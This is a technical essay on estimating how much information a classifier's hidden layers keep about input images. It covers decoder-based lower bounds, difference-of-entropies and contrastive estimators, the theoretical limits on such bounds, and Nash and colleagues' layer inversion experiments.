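A decoder trained with squared error outputs a single picture. We can turn that picture into a distribution by putting a Gaussian of the same width around every colour value and rounding to whole numbers, which gives a valid but very loose bound. If the decoder's typical error is s levels out of 255, the average code length is about log₂(4.13 s) bits per colour value, or 5.4 bits for an error of 10 levels. PixelCNN++ achieves 2.92 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10 without seeing any representation. The entropy cannot be higher than that, so the bound would be negative. It can only be positive if the decoder's typical error is below about 1.8 levels.

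**GANs.** A generative adversarial network learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. It doesn't give the probability of a particular picture, so it can't provide a bound on the mutual information, however realistic its samples are. Nash and colleagues add that in one such model, the stacked GAN, how varied the samples are depends on a weight set by hand, so their spread is also a poor guide to what h leaves undetermined about the input.

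**Variational autoencoders.** Used as a decoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) first draws a random code and then a picture that depends on the code and on h. The exact probability of a picture involves every possible code, which is too much to compute, so the model supplies a figure L that is never above log q(x|h) on average. Hence

I(x;h) ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x|h)] ≥ H(x) + E[L]

The bound survives, with a second gap on top of the first.

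**Normalising flows.** A flow is an invertible network that turns pictures into simple noise. It gives an exact probability density for continuous values, but a density can exceed 1. On whole-number data it can grow without limit, by piling up in ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers, and the supposed bound would grow with it. The usual remedy, dequantisation, adds a random fraction u between 0 and 1 to each colour value. The probability of the original picture x is the density averaged over u, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

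log P(x) = log E[q(x + u)] ≥ E[log q(x + u)]

Salimans and colleagues tried this on their own network in place of the rounding formula, and its score worsened from 2.92 to 3.11 bits per dimension, a loss of about 580 bits per picture. Flow++ (2019) learns the shape of the added noise, which should reduce this loss. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives its CIFAR-10 score as 3.08. Flows have recently attracted new interest. The model in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is trained end to end on likelihood and handles pictures up to 256 pixels wide. However, its samples pass through a separate denoising procedure, so they may not be direct samples from the distribution that supplies the log-probability.

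**Diffusion models.** These models learn to remove noise added to pictures during training. Many of them train on a bound on the log-probability, as VAEs do. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) derives such a bound and reports 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. It also reports 3.01, 2.91 and 2.59 on ImageNet pictures 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide, which it describes as the best results to date. On CIFAR-10, the improvement over PixelCNN++ is 0.42 bits per dimension, or about 1,290 bits per picture, which is far more than most effects researchers want to measure. Parts of the theory are exact only in the limit of very small noise, so the guarantee needs more checking than it does for PixelCNN++. The scores are also for models without h, and the improvement might be larger or smaller when the decoder is conditioned on h.

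A diffusion model can also calculate a log-probability by solving a differential equation that turns the picture smoothly into noise. This gives the exact density in theory, but the calculation needs a numerical solver and usually a random approximation, and the resulting errors can make the value too high or too low. *StAD* (2026) compares two ways of doing the calculation for the same models. The averages differ by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on small ImageNet pictures, or roughly 60 and 215 bits per picture. For comparison, the smallest fall during training that Darlow and Storkey report for a layer of their classifier is 67 nats, about 97 bits.

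| Decoder | What it supplies for a given picture | Bound on I(x;h)? | CIFAR-10 score without h (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | exact log-probability | yes | 2.92 |
| Squared error, read as a rounded Gaussian | exact log-probability | yes, but very loose | – |
| GAN | nothing | no | – |
| VAE (a strong model of 2016) | lower bound on log-probability | yes, with an extra gap | 3.11 |
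| Flow with added noise (Flow++) | lower bound on log-probability | yes, with an extra gap | 3.08 |
| Diffusion, trained on a bound (Shen and colleagues) | lower bound on log-probability | yes, with an extra gap | 2.50 |
| Diffusion, by differential equation | numerical estimate | only approximately | – |

A better model can more than make up for the extra gap, as the diffusion score of 2.50 suggests.

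### Estimators without a bound

Some recent methods use diffusion models to estimate the mutual information directly. They train a network to remove noise from x with the help of h, and another (or the same one) to do it without h. If h is informative, the two outputs differ. Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

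I(x;h) ≈ ∫ ½ σ(s)² E‖e(xₛ, s, h) − e(xₛ, s)‖² ds

where xₛ is the picture at noise level s, e is the network's output and σ(s) is the strength of the noise added at that level. With perfect networks, the formula is correct up to a small remainder. With real ones, the result can be too high or too low. A square is never negative, so two imperfect networks that disagree at random would indicate some information even between unrelated quantities.

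*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) classifies the current methods. MINDE, which uses a formula of this type, is approximate. InfoBridge uses an exact expression, but its accuracy depends entirely on how well its networks have learned. *FMMI* (2025) uses flow matching, in which a network learns the velocities that carry one distribution into another. Its estimate converges to the true value under certain assumptions, but a finite run can give a value that is too high or too low. None of the three gives a lower bound. Foresti and colleagues also tested estimators on data with known mutual information, including data built from real pictures, and found that no class of estimator was best in every test.

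These methods have an advantage for pictures because errors common to both networks cancel. Premkumar tested this on Gaussian data whose mutual information is known. The networks modelled the full distribution poorly but still estimated the mutual information correctly. However, the errors stopped cancelling when the conditioning variable became an almost deterministic function of x. A hidden layer without randomness is a deterministic function of x, so success with class labels or noisy conditions does not necessarily carry over to it.

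### When a strong decoder neglects h

Neighbouring pixels provide most of the information needed to predict the next pixel. Salimans and colleagues showed this by restricting PixelCNN++ to a window of 60 earlier pixels. The best restricted version still reached 3.07 bits per dimension, against 2.92 for the full model and 8 for a uniform guess. It therefore achieved 97 percent of the full model's reduction from the uniform guess, although pictures generated by models with such small windows lack any overall structure. Premkumar finds something similar in diffusion models, where most of the information in the network is about fine local detail and very little is about the link between picture and label.

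A decoder can therefore score well while making hardly any use of h. Some of this neglect is harmless. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(x;h) = Σᵢ I(xᵢ; h | x₁,…,xᵢ₋₁)

so h counts at each pixel only for what the earlier pixels have not already revealed. If h records that the sky is orange, this helps with the first few pixels of sky. After that the decoder can see the colour for itself, and ignoring h costs nothing. The bound suffers only where h would have improved a prediction and the decoder fails to use it.

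Comparing decoder scores can easily miss a small contribution, such as that of a class label. When Salimans and colleagues conditioned PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 class labels, its score got slightly worse, from 2.92 to 2.94 bits per dimension, because the model overfitted more easily. A label with ten possible values can carry at most 3.3 bits of information about the image, but subtracting the two scores across the whole image would give an estimate of about minus 60 bits.

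Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Deep Latent-Variable Models*, explain why some models abandon the representation altogether. They study VAEs, in which an encoder turns x into a random code z and a decoder tries to recover x from z. Two quantities enclose the information in the code:

H − D ≤ I(x;z) ≤ R

H is the entropy of the data. D, the distortion, is the decoder's average negative log-probability, so the left side is the familiar lower bound. R, the rate, is the average KL divergence of the encoder's distribution for z from a reference distribution m(z). The model can learn m(z), which is the same for every x.

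A standard VAE minimises D + R. The two inequalities imply that D + R is at least H, and an ideal model can reach H in many ways. Its training objective is the same whether the code carries everything (R = H, D = 0) or nothing (R = 0, D = H). A weak decoder cannot get D down to H without the code, but an autoregressive decoder comes close, so training may well end with an empty code.

Alemi and colleagues trained a VAE with a PixelCNN++ decoder on black-and-white MNIST digits, minimising D + βR for different values of β:

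| β | R (nats) | D (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.05 | 156 | 4.8 |

At β = 1.10 the decoder ignored the code. Given the code for an 8, it drew a convincing 3. At β = 1.00 the sum D + R was almost the same (80.3 nats, compared with 80.6 at β = 1.10), but the reconstructions kept the digit's class and stroke width. The proposed remedy is to lower β, which reduces the penalty for putting information into the code.

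Their account concerns an encoder and a decoder that learn together. In the measurements of Nash and of Darlow, the classifier is frozen, so its representation h cannot become empty while the decoder trains. The decoder minimises D alone, so it is not penalised for using h, and there is no β to lower if it ignores h. The lowest possible D is H(x|h), but a decoder that ignores h can get no lower than H(x). Ignoring h completely is therefore never optimal if the frozen layer carries any information about x.

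The decoder can still neglect h because its capacity is limited, it overfits or its training stops too early. This is hard to detect from the score alone, so Darlow and Storkey also trained an unconditional PixelCNN++ on CINIC-10, which reached 3.58 bits per dimension. A decoder that is given h and scores no better than this has found nothing in h that it can use, though h may still contain thousands of bits about the picture.

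## Turning log-likelihoods into an amount of information

The 3.58 bits per dimension that Darlow and Storkey report for their unconditional PixelCNN++ is an average over the colour values of a picture. Mutual information is a total for the whole picture, so the score has to be multiplied by the number of colour values. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 of them, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so

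1 bit per dimension = 3,072 × 0.693 ≈ 2,129 nats per picture

Encoding an average CINIC-10 picture with the unconditional model therefore takes about 7,623 nats (10,998 bits). With a uniform distribution over the 256 levels, it takes 8 bits per dimension, or 17,035 nats per picture.

The conversion factor depends on the size of the picture. For a greyscale MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels, 1 bit per dimension is only 543 nats. Bits per dimension work well for comparing image models, but they make the differences between layers look small. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is 21 nats on a CINIC-10 picture, and the smallest fall during training that Darlow and Storkey report, 67 nats, is about 0.03 bits per dimension. If a paper gives CINIC-10 scores to two decimals, rounding alone can change the difference between two scores by up to 21 nats.

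### The unknown entropy of pictures

Researchers can estimate the conditional cross-entropy by averaging over held-out pictures, but the other term in the bound, H(x), depends on the true probability of every possible photograph, which nobody knows. Counting how often each picture occurs doesn't help, because in a set of 90,000 different pictures each occurs once. Treating these frequencies as probabilities gives an entropy of ln 90,000, or 11.4 nats, whatever the pictures show. H(x) is known only when somebody has designed the data, as Barber and Agakov did when they had each mobile phone send one random bit.

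One way to avoid the problem is to leave out H(x), as Nash and colleagues and Darlow and Storkey do, which makes the resulting numbers negative. For example, Nash and colleagues report −704.01 nats for the third layer of one classifier, which means the bound is H(x) − 704.01 nats.

Nash and colleagues also mention the alternative of estimating H(x) with an unconditional model and subtracting the estimated conditional entropy. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, call this the difference-of-entropies (DoE) estimator. It gives an absolute figure, but no longer a lower bound.

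### Why the subtraction can overshoot

An unconditional model has a gap too. Its cross-entropy exceeds H(x) by the KL divergence of its distribution from the true one, just as the decoder's cross-entropy exceeds H(x|h). Subtracting gives

DoE = [H(x) + unconditional gap] − [H(x|h) + conditional gap]

= I(x;h) + unconditional gap − conditional gap

The conditional gap lowers the estimate, as before, but the unconditional gap raises it. If the unconditional gap is larger, the estimate is too high.

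The pair layer from the eight-number example, which holds 2 bits, shows both outcomes. Suppose the unconditional model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of four numbers and 0.05 to each of the other four. Its cross-entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, although H(x) is 3 bits. With the perfect decoder, whose cross-entropy is 1 bit, DoE gives 2.32 bits, which is more than the layer holds. With the cautious decoder, whose cross-entropy is 1.32 bits, DoE gives exactly 2 bits, but only because the two models' errors of 0.32 bits happen to cancel.

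For images the errors can be much larger. Suppose that a decoder for some layer reaches 3.30 bits per dimension on CINIC-10, or 7,027 nats. Subtracting this from the unconditional 7,623 nats gives a DoE estimate of 596 nats. Now suppose that the true entropy is 7,300 nats and that the decoder's 7,027 nats is 200 above the true conditional entropy. The layer then holds 7,300 − 6,827 = 473 nats, so DoE is 123 nats too high. The proper lower bound would be 7,300 − 7,027 = 273 nats, but calculating it requires the true entropy, which we don't know in practice.

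These entropies are invented, but large unconditional gaps do exist. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model of Shen, Gan and Ling beat the unconditional PixelCNN++ by 0.42 bits per dimension, or 894 nats per picture. If its score is sound, PixelCNN++ overstates the entropy of these pictures by at least that much. Replacing the unconditional PixelCNN++ score with the diffusion model's score, while keeping the PixelCNN++ decoders, would lower every DoE estimate by 894 nats without providing any new information about the layers. The two models in the subtraction should therefore be as similar as possible, in the hope that their gaps are similar too.

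### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

We would need a guaranteed lower bound on H(x) to turn the subtraction back into a bound. McAllester and Stratos proved that we cannot get a useful one from samples alone.

Their theorem covers any procedure that takes N pairs of picture and representation and returns a number B. Suppose that, for every possible distribution of the pairs, B is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. This makes B a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. Then, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

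B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

For Darlow and Storkey's 90,000 evaluation pictures, the ceiling is 2 × 11.41 + 5, or about 27.8 nats. Adding the decoder's 90,000 training pictures raises it to only 29.2 nats. Guaranteeing 1,000 nats this way would take about 10²¹⁶ pictures.

The proof works through the entropy. For digital pictures, I(x;h) can't exceed H(x), so a guaranteed lower bound on I(x;h) is also a guaranteed lower bound on H(x). McAllester and Stratos then construct a second distribution with a small entropy that produces samples of the same kind as the true one. They sort all possible pictures by probability and leave the kN² most probable ones as they are, where k is a constant. They take all the remaining probability, spread it evenly over the next kN² pictures, and give the rest zero. Only 2kN² pictures are now possible, so the entropy is at most

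ln(2kN²) = 2 ln N + ln 2k

Under both distributions, each picture outside the top kN² is so improbable that N draws will almost certainly not repeat any of them. There are about N²/2 pairs of draws, and each pair coincides in this region with probability at most 1/(kN²), so the chance of any repeat is at most about 1/(2k). The pattern of repeats is therefore the same under both distributions, and if we assume nothing about the distribution, this pattern is the only information about entropy in a sample. To keep its guarantee, the procedure must return no more than 2 ln N + ln 2k when the sample comes from the small distribution. Because the sample doesn't distinguish the two distributions, the procedure must return an equally low number for the true one. With k = 34, the chance of a repeat is about 1.5 percent and ln 2k is 4.2, which is within the theorem's constant of 5.

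For N = 90,000 and k = 34, the second distribution allows about 550 billion different photographs. A sample of 90,000 from it would look ordinary, yet its entropy would be at most 27 nats, and no layer could hold more information than that about the input. A model that knew which photographs were possible could predict them far better than PixelCNN++ does. McAllester and Stratos say that we can't rule out such a "superintelligent" model, and that a large lower bound on entropy would prove that none exists.

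Photographs are surely more varied than that, but we know this from outside the sample. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) similarly shows that, for continuous data, even an ordinary confidence interval for the entropy or the mutual information is impossible without assumptions. In its example for mutual information, y is nearly always independent of x, but very rarely it is an almost exact copy. The copies can be so rare that N samples probably contain none, and so exact that the mutual information is as large as we like.

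Pichler and colleagues obtain a confidence interval for entropy by assuming that the data lie in a known bounded region and that the density changes no faster than a known rate. Both assumptions are needed, and no sample can confirm them. Their estimator counts samples in a grid of cells and needs far more samples than cells to be accurate. This makes it impractical for pictures, since a 32 by 32 colour picture would need 2³⁰⁷² cells even with only two cells per colour value. Pichler and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept.

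### What researchers can still measure

The theorem concerns lower bounds, and the conditional cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(x|h). McAllester and Stratos show that ordinary samples are enough to estimate a cross-entropy, however large it is. If a decoder's loss on a picture always lies between 0 and F, its average over N new pictures is within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. PixelCNN++ has no convenient F, but we can give it one by mixing in 1 percent of a uniform distribution over all pictures. This adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss on any picture and caps the loss at about 17,040 nats. With 90,000 pictures and 99 percent confidence, the margin is then 92 nats either way, on a total of several thousand. The formula allows for the worst possible spread of losses, so the real error is normally much smaller.

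The decoder therefore still gives a lower bound, I(x;h) ≥ H(x) − cross-entropy. We can estimate the cross-entropy well from samples, but we can't estimate H(x) from them. If we know H(x) from another source, as with the mobile phones, the bound can be large. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee then holds only for distributions with that entropy.

Samples are also enough to measure the difference between two decoders' scores. H(x) cancels in this difference, but the unknown gaps between the bounds and the true mutual information remain. To guarantee that layer 1 holds more information about x than layer 2, we would need a lower bound on H(x|h₂), which is no easier to get without assumptions than a lower bound on H(x).

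### How well the difference of entropies does

DoE comes with no guarantee but may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos first tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose mutual information follows from a formula. They compared it with several lower-bound estimators that train a network to score how well x and y fit together, including MINE, NWJ (proposed by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan in 2010) and the contrastive estimator. They trained every estimator for 3,000 steps, using 128 new pairs per step.

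| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoE with Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| DoE with logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| Contrastive | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |

DoE was the only accurate method at the highest value. McAllester and Stratos tuned each method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, so the table shows every method at its best. Nobody can tune this way with real data. They add that MINE and NWJ were highly unstable and that the larger values from these two methods aren't typical.

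The test was also easy for DoE because the Gaussian models had the right shape and the logistic models were close to it. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, made it harder by cubing every value of y. Cubing is one-to-one, so the mutual information stays the same, but y no longer has a Gaussian shape. The original DoE had a large bias on the cubed data.

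McAllester and Stratos also tried DoE on text, using a standard language model for the unconditional part and a translation model for the conditional part. They estimated 120.34 bits for pairs of related news articles and 54.72 bits for English sentences and their German translations, but the true values are unknown. For randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, they got −2.38 and −2.64 bits. Apart from sampling error, these figures equal the unconditional gap minus the conditional gap, so the two gaps were nearly equal when the second text was uninformative. This doesn't show that they stay nearly equal when the second text is informative.

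Ni and Lotz try to keep the gaps matched by using one network for both models, with the connections from y switched off for the unconditional model and on for the conditional one. On the cubed data, this removed a bias that two separate networks of the same design showed when the true information was close to zero. In another test, where only two pairs of coordinates were correlated, the separate networks did better at higher values of the true information. Foresti and colleagues describe the problem as an inconsistency between separately trained models, since averaging the conditional model over y should give the unconditional one but generally doesn't. They note that sharing a network reduces the problem, but without a formal guarantee. For PixelCNN++, the equivalent would be a single decoder that sees h for some training pictures and a blank for others.

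### Contrastive bounds

A contrastive estimator avoids the unknown entropy because its network only has to pick the right picture out of K candidates. The right picture's position is chosen uniformly at random, so the entropy of that position is ln K. The lower bound is ln K minus the network's cross-entropy, and computing it doesn't require a model of photographs.

The contrastive estimate cannot exceed ln K because cross-entropy is never negative. In the table above, K was 128, and the estimate stopped at ln 128, or 4.85. Poole and colleagues observe that once the estimate reaches this ceiling, its error grows with the true information. NWJ has no ceiling and is correct on average if its scoring network is perfect, but it varies widely from batch to batch when the information is large and the batch is small.

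Increasing K doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) point out that the contrastive bound stays below the mutual information for every finite K, even when log K is higher than the mutual information. In the pair layer with four candidates, each of the three wrong numbers has a one in four chance of falling in the same pair as the right one, and when that happens even a perfect network has to guess. The bound is therefore 1.32 bits instead of 2. With 64 candidates it is 1.97. (Ryu and colleagues also derive a formula for the highest possible value of the bound, which gives 1.19 and 1.93 bits here. The pair layer's values are higher, so the formula can't hold in general.) They propose adding one more possible answer, that none of the candidates is right. This lets the network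 learn the actual ratio of probabilities, from which they estimate the mutual information directly. The limit of McAllester and Stratos no longer applies to this estimate, but the estimate isn't a lower bound either.

A layer that has kept only the main colours and rough layout can probably supply the 10 bits needed to tell one photograph from 1,023 others, so it would score almost as high as a layer that has kept every blade of grass. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues describe the same effect in networks trained with contrastive objectives (*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, 2019). These networks often represent only a few of the objects in a scene, since a few are enough to pick out the right image.

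### What to report

A total in nats or bits per picture is more useful than bits per dimension alone. A paper that reports a decoder score should also give the number of colour values and say whether H(x) is missing, known or estimated, so that readers can work out what the score measures. If H(x) is estimated, the paper should give both cross-entropies so that readers can redo the subtraction when a better unconditional model appears.

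The paper should also report which pictures were used to train the classifier, to train the decoder and to compute the score, and how many were in each set. It should give the decoder's architecture, how h enters it, the dropout rates, the number of updates, and whether the validation score was still improving when training ended. Any of these can change the gap.

For a comparison between two layers, the natural unit is the difference on a single picture:

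dᵢ = log q₁(xᵢ|h₁) − log q₂(xᵢ|h₂)

The average of dᵢ is the difference between the two scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √N. Pairing matters because pictures differ greatly in difficulty. For example, any decoder gives a plain blue sky a much higher log-probability than it gives a hedge. Suppose that each decoder's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1,000 nats over 10,000 pictures, and that the two decoders' values have a correlation of 0.99. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 nats with pairing, compared with 14 nats if we treat the two averages as independent.

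This standard error covers only the choice of test pictures. A decoder that starts from different random weights, or sees its training pictures in a different order, will get a slightly different score. Researchers should therefore train each decoder several times and report the spread. At 15 days per run, that may be impractical for every layer, but repeating the runs for even one layer would give an idea of how large the spread is. If only the best run goes into the final figure, researchers should choose it using validation pictures, because choosing it on the evaluation set inflates the score.

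Nash and colleagues compared classifiers on affNIST, a set of handwritten digits shifted, rotated and stretched on a 40 by 40 canvas. The log-likelihood for the third layer was −699.55 nats in an ordinary convolutional network and −704.01 in one with global pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture. They conclude that global pooling discards an estimated 4.5 nats. This is 0.004 bits per dimension, and both networks would score 0.63 when rounded to two decimals. They give neither a standard error nor results from repeated runs. With thousands of test pictures and a paired comparison, 4.5 nats could easily be far outside the sampling error, but it could also be no more than the difference between two training runs of the same decoder. Because the conclusion is about global pooling in general, the classifiers would also need to be trained several times.

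## Comparing layers and architectures, and reading the samples

The affNIST comparison was a side experiment. In their main one, Nash and colleagues measured the bound at successive layers of three small classifiers. The classifiers' test accuracy is 99.6 percent on MNIST digits, 93.3 percent on SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), and 81.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

All three classifiers have two convolutional layers with 5 by 5 pixel filters, each layer followed by a ReLU and max pooling. Layer 3 then has 256 units and is followed by ten class scores. The MNIST classifier has 32 filters in each convolutional layer, while the other two have 64 in the first and 128 in the second.

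If the pooling patches measure 2 by 2, as is usual, the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph become 12,544 numbers after the first layer, 3,200 after the second, 256 after the third and 10 at the end. Compared with the picture, the first layer has about four times as many numbers and the second still has slightly more.

### Where the bound falls most

Nash and colleagues trained four PixelCNN++ decoders for each classifier, one for each of the three layers and one for the class scores, making twelve in all. They also trained decoders with squared error for comparison.

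Samples from the first layer are almost indistinguishable from the original picture. In samples from the second layer, objects keep their places, styles and colours, but finer details vary. Samples from the third layer vary much more, especially for CIFAR-10, though they still share the original's colours, the structure of its objects and the texture of the scene. Even the class scores preserve a surprising amount of the input. For MNIST, the ten scores are enough to reproduce the style and slant of the handwriting.

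Nash and colleagues connect this with "dark knowledge", an idea Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015. The probabilities that a classifier gives to the wrong classes describe a picture in some detail. For example, a 7 that gets a small probability of being a 1 probably looks different from one that gets a small probability of being a 2.

The largest visible loss in the samples is therefore between the second and third layers. The bound also falls with depth, but its largest drop by far is between the first and second layers, where the samples hardly change. Nash and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that people underestimate how much of the information in a picture is fine pixel detail.

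For example, suppose the first layer narrows each colour value to two neighbouring levels and the second narrows it only to four neighbouring levels, with all the levels equally likely and independent of other pixels. The second layer then holds 1 bit less per colour value, or 3,072 bits (2,129 nats) less per picture. Each colour value in a reconstruction from the second layer would be off by at most three levels out of 255, which nobody would notice.

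Now suppose that a layer loses the object's class (one of ten), its position (one of 1,024) and its main colour (one of 1,000). If all the possibilities are equally likely, the layer loses about 23 bits. The reconstruction would show a different object in a different place, yet the bound would fall less than a hundredth as far.

PixelCNN++ can also soon infer where a dog is from the first few pixels, as it can the colour of a sky, even if the layer has lost this information. Random variation in one pixel doesn't help predict the next, so losing it makes the decoder's predictions slightly worse at each of thousands of pixels. Once layer 2 has lost this fine variation, later layers have fewer bits left to lose, although their losses are more visible.

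### Evidence that detail dominates

Nash and colleagues support their explanation by citing the popularity of perceptual losses, which compare pictures by their activations in a trained network instead of pixel by pixel. This is rather weak evidence, because it shows that pixel error is a poor measure of what people notice but not how many bits the unnoticed part contains.

Diffusion models provide something closer to a measurement. Premkumar calculated the "neural entropy" of several image models, which is the amount of information that a diffusion network supplies while turning random noise into pictures. He compared it with the estimated mutual information between the pictures and their class labels:

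| Data set | Neural entropy (nats) | Estimated information about the label (nats) | Maximum possible for the label (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,017.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,776.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 29,586.2 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

The label estimates all exceed the maximum possible values, which Premkumar attributes to imperfect learning. Even so, the CIFAR-10 estimate is only about 0.1 percent of the neural entropy.

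Neural entropy is larger when the pictures are more predictable, because the network then has to remove more of the randomness it started with. It is therefore different from the entropy H(x) of the pictures, and we can't use these figures to tell how many nats a hidden layer could lose. They show that a network can need thousands of nats to generate pictures accurately when only a few of those nats concern what the picture is of.

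To examine the kind of information involved, Premkumar also paired a diffusion decoder with encoders that produce two codes for each picture. One code guides the decoder through the first nine-tenths of the denoising process, and the other guides it through the last tenth, when little noise is left and the decoder is filling in texture. He gave neither encoder any class labels. When he plotted the codes, those for the early stages formed groups that matched the MNIST digits, while those for the last tenth showed almost no such structure. CIFAR-10 gave a similar, though less tidy, result. The network also supplied information at by far the highest rate near the end of denoising, where the codes had little to do with the class.

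In a smaller test, he compressed each MNIST digit into two numbers. The codes for different digits formed distinct clusters when the decoder was trained on squared error, but the clusters blended together with a diffusion decoder, which also has to reproduce fine detail. His explanation is that this detail is much the same for every digit and overwhelms the differences between digits.

This makes Nash and colleagues' explanation plausible but doesn't prove that it accounts for the whole drop in their classifiers. Part of the drop may come from their decoders, because for SVHN and CIFAR-10 they trained the first-layer decoders with much less dropout than the second-layer ones. For MNIST the rates were equal, so dropout can't explain a drop there. The second layer may also be harder to decode. With 2 by 2 pooling, each position in its CIFAR-10 maps stands for an area of roughly 6 by 6 pixels,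 compared with about 2 by 2 in the first layer. After resizing, all the pixels in that area receive much the same signal from h, and the decoder has to determine which part of the signal concerns which pixel.

Training decoders to predict a coarse version of each picture, for example 8 by 8 pixels with 16 levels per colour, could separate these explanations. The derivation of the bound works for any digital quantity calculated from x, so the result would still be a lower bound, but on the information about the coarse picture. If the large drop between the first two layers disappeared, fine detail would be the likely cause. If the drop remained, either the second layer has lost more than fine detail or its decoder can't read the coarser information that is still there.

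### Global pooling and the position of a digit

The affNIST experiment has the opposite difficulty, because the samples differ obviously even though the scores are nearly the same. Nash and colleagues trained three classifiers on these shifted and distorted digits and inverted layer 3 of each. The classifiers were the ordinary convolutional network, the one with global pooling, and a network that replaces the convolutional layers with fully connected layers of 2,048 units.

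| Classifier | Accuracy | Layer 3 score, without H(x) (nats) | Digit's position in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 95.0% | −715.17 | stays the same |
| Convolutional | 98.7% | −699.55 | stays the same |
| Convolutional with global pooling | 98.9% | −704.01 | varies |

The two convolutional networks differ by 4.46 nats. If one layer preserved the digit's exact position and the other left N equally likely positions, the difference would be ln N nats, so 4.46 nats corresponds to about 86 positions. That is a plausible size for a loss of position, since a 28 by 28 pixel frame fits onto a 40 by 40 canvas in 169 places, and losing all information about position would remove 5.1 nats if those places were equally likely.

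But 4.46 nats could equally be 86 styles of handwriting, or an extra uncertainty of 0.003 nats in each of the 1,600 pixels. We need the samples to tell these cases apart. For the network with global pooling, they show the digit in different places while its style and rotation stay the same. The squared-error reconstruction for this network is a blur, which suggests that position is missing but gives no sign that style and rotation have survived.

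The architecture independently supports this. With 2 by 2 pooling in both layers, shifting a digit by four pixels shifts the second layer's responses by one cell. Global pooling then keeps only each filter's strongest response, which usually stays the same wherever it occurs. When it does, layer 3 receives identical numbers for two different pictures, so the loss of information is real and not just a failure of the decoder.

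These results don't show that position accounts for exactly 4.46 nats. The pooled network may have kept other features better than the ordinary one, which would hide part of the loss of position information, and the two decoders' bounds may fall below the true mutual information by different amounts.

The fully connected network's result is harder to interpret. Its samples preserve the digit's position, yet it scores 11.2 nats lower than the network that loses position and 15.6 nats lower than the ordinary convolutional network. Nash and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks preserve more information about the input, but PixelCNN++ may just be worse at decoding the fully connected network's code.

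They were surprised that the ordinary convolutional network still represents position in layer 3, and they suggest this may explain why it is less accurate than the pooled network, since its last step must learn to ignore position. But the two accuracies differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so there isn't much to explain. Preserving position also can't be the main reason the fully connected network reaches only 95.0 percent, because the ordinary convolutional network preserves it too and does nearly as well as the pooled one.

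### Feeding samples back through the network

The argument about position depends on interpreting the samples correctly, but they come from the decoder's distribution, not the true one. The decoder will vary features that h fixes if it uses h poorly, and it will repeat features that h leaves open if it has collapsed to a single output.

Nash and colleagues test for the first error with a round-trip check. They draw a sample from the decoder, run it through the classifier, and measure how far its activations are from the original h. If the classifier is deterministic, any picture that produces h has a distance of exactly zero, so a larger distance means the decoder generated a picture that is inconsistent with h.

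No practical decoder gets to zero, so the distances need a yardstick. Nash and colleagues use the nearest picture in the training set. The table gives the average distance in activations for 500 test pictures from each data set, smaller being better:

| Data set | Layer | Nearest training picture | One random sample | Closest of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
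| MNIST | 2 | 0.0495 | 0.0165 | 0.0140 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| SVHN | 1 | 0.0535 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| SVHN | 2 | 0.0674 | 0.0280 | 0.0243 |
| SVHN | 3 | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.0411 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.0956 | 0.0643 | 0.0573 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.528 | 0.739 | 0.579 |

(The distances are comparable within a row but not between layers, whose activations may have quite different sizes.)

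At the first layer, a random sample is between 10 and 52 times closer to the original than the nearest training picture is. The advantage shrinks at the second layer and disappears at the third, where a random sample is further away than the training picture for all three data sets. The closest of ten samples at the third layer is closer than the training picture for MNIST and SVHN. For CIFAR-10 it is about 10 percent further away, and a single sample is 40 percent further away.

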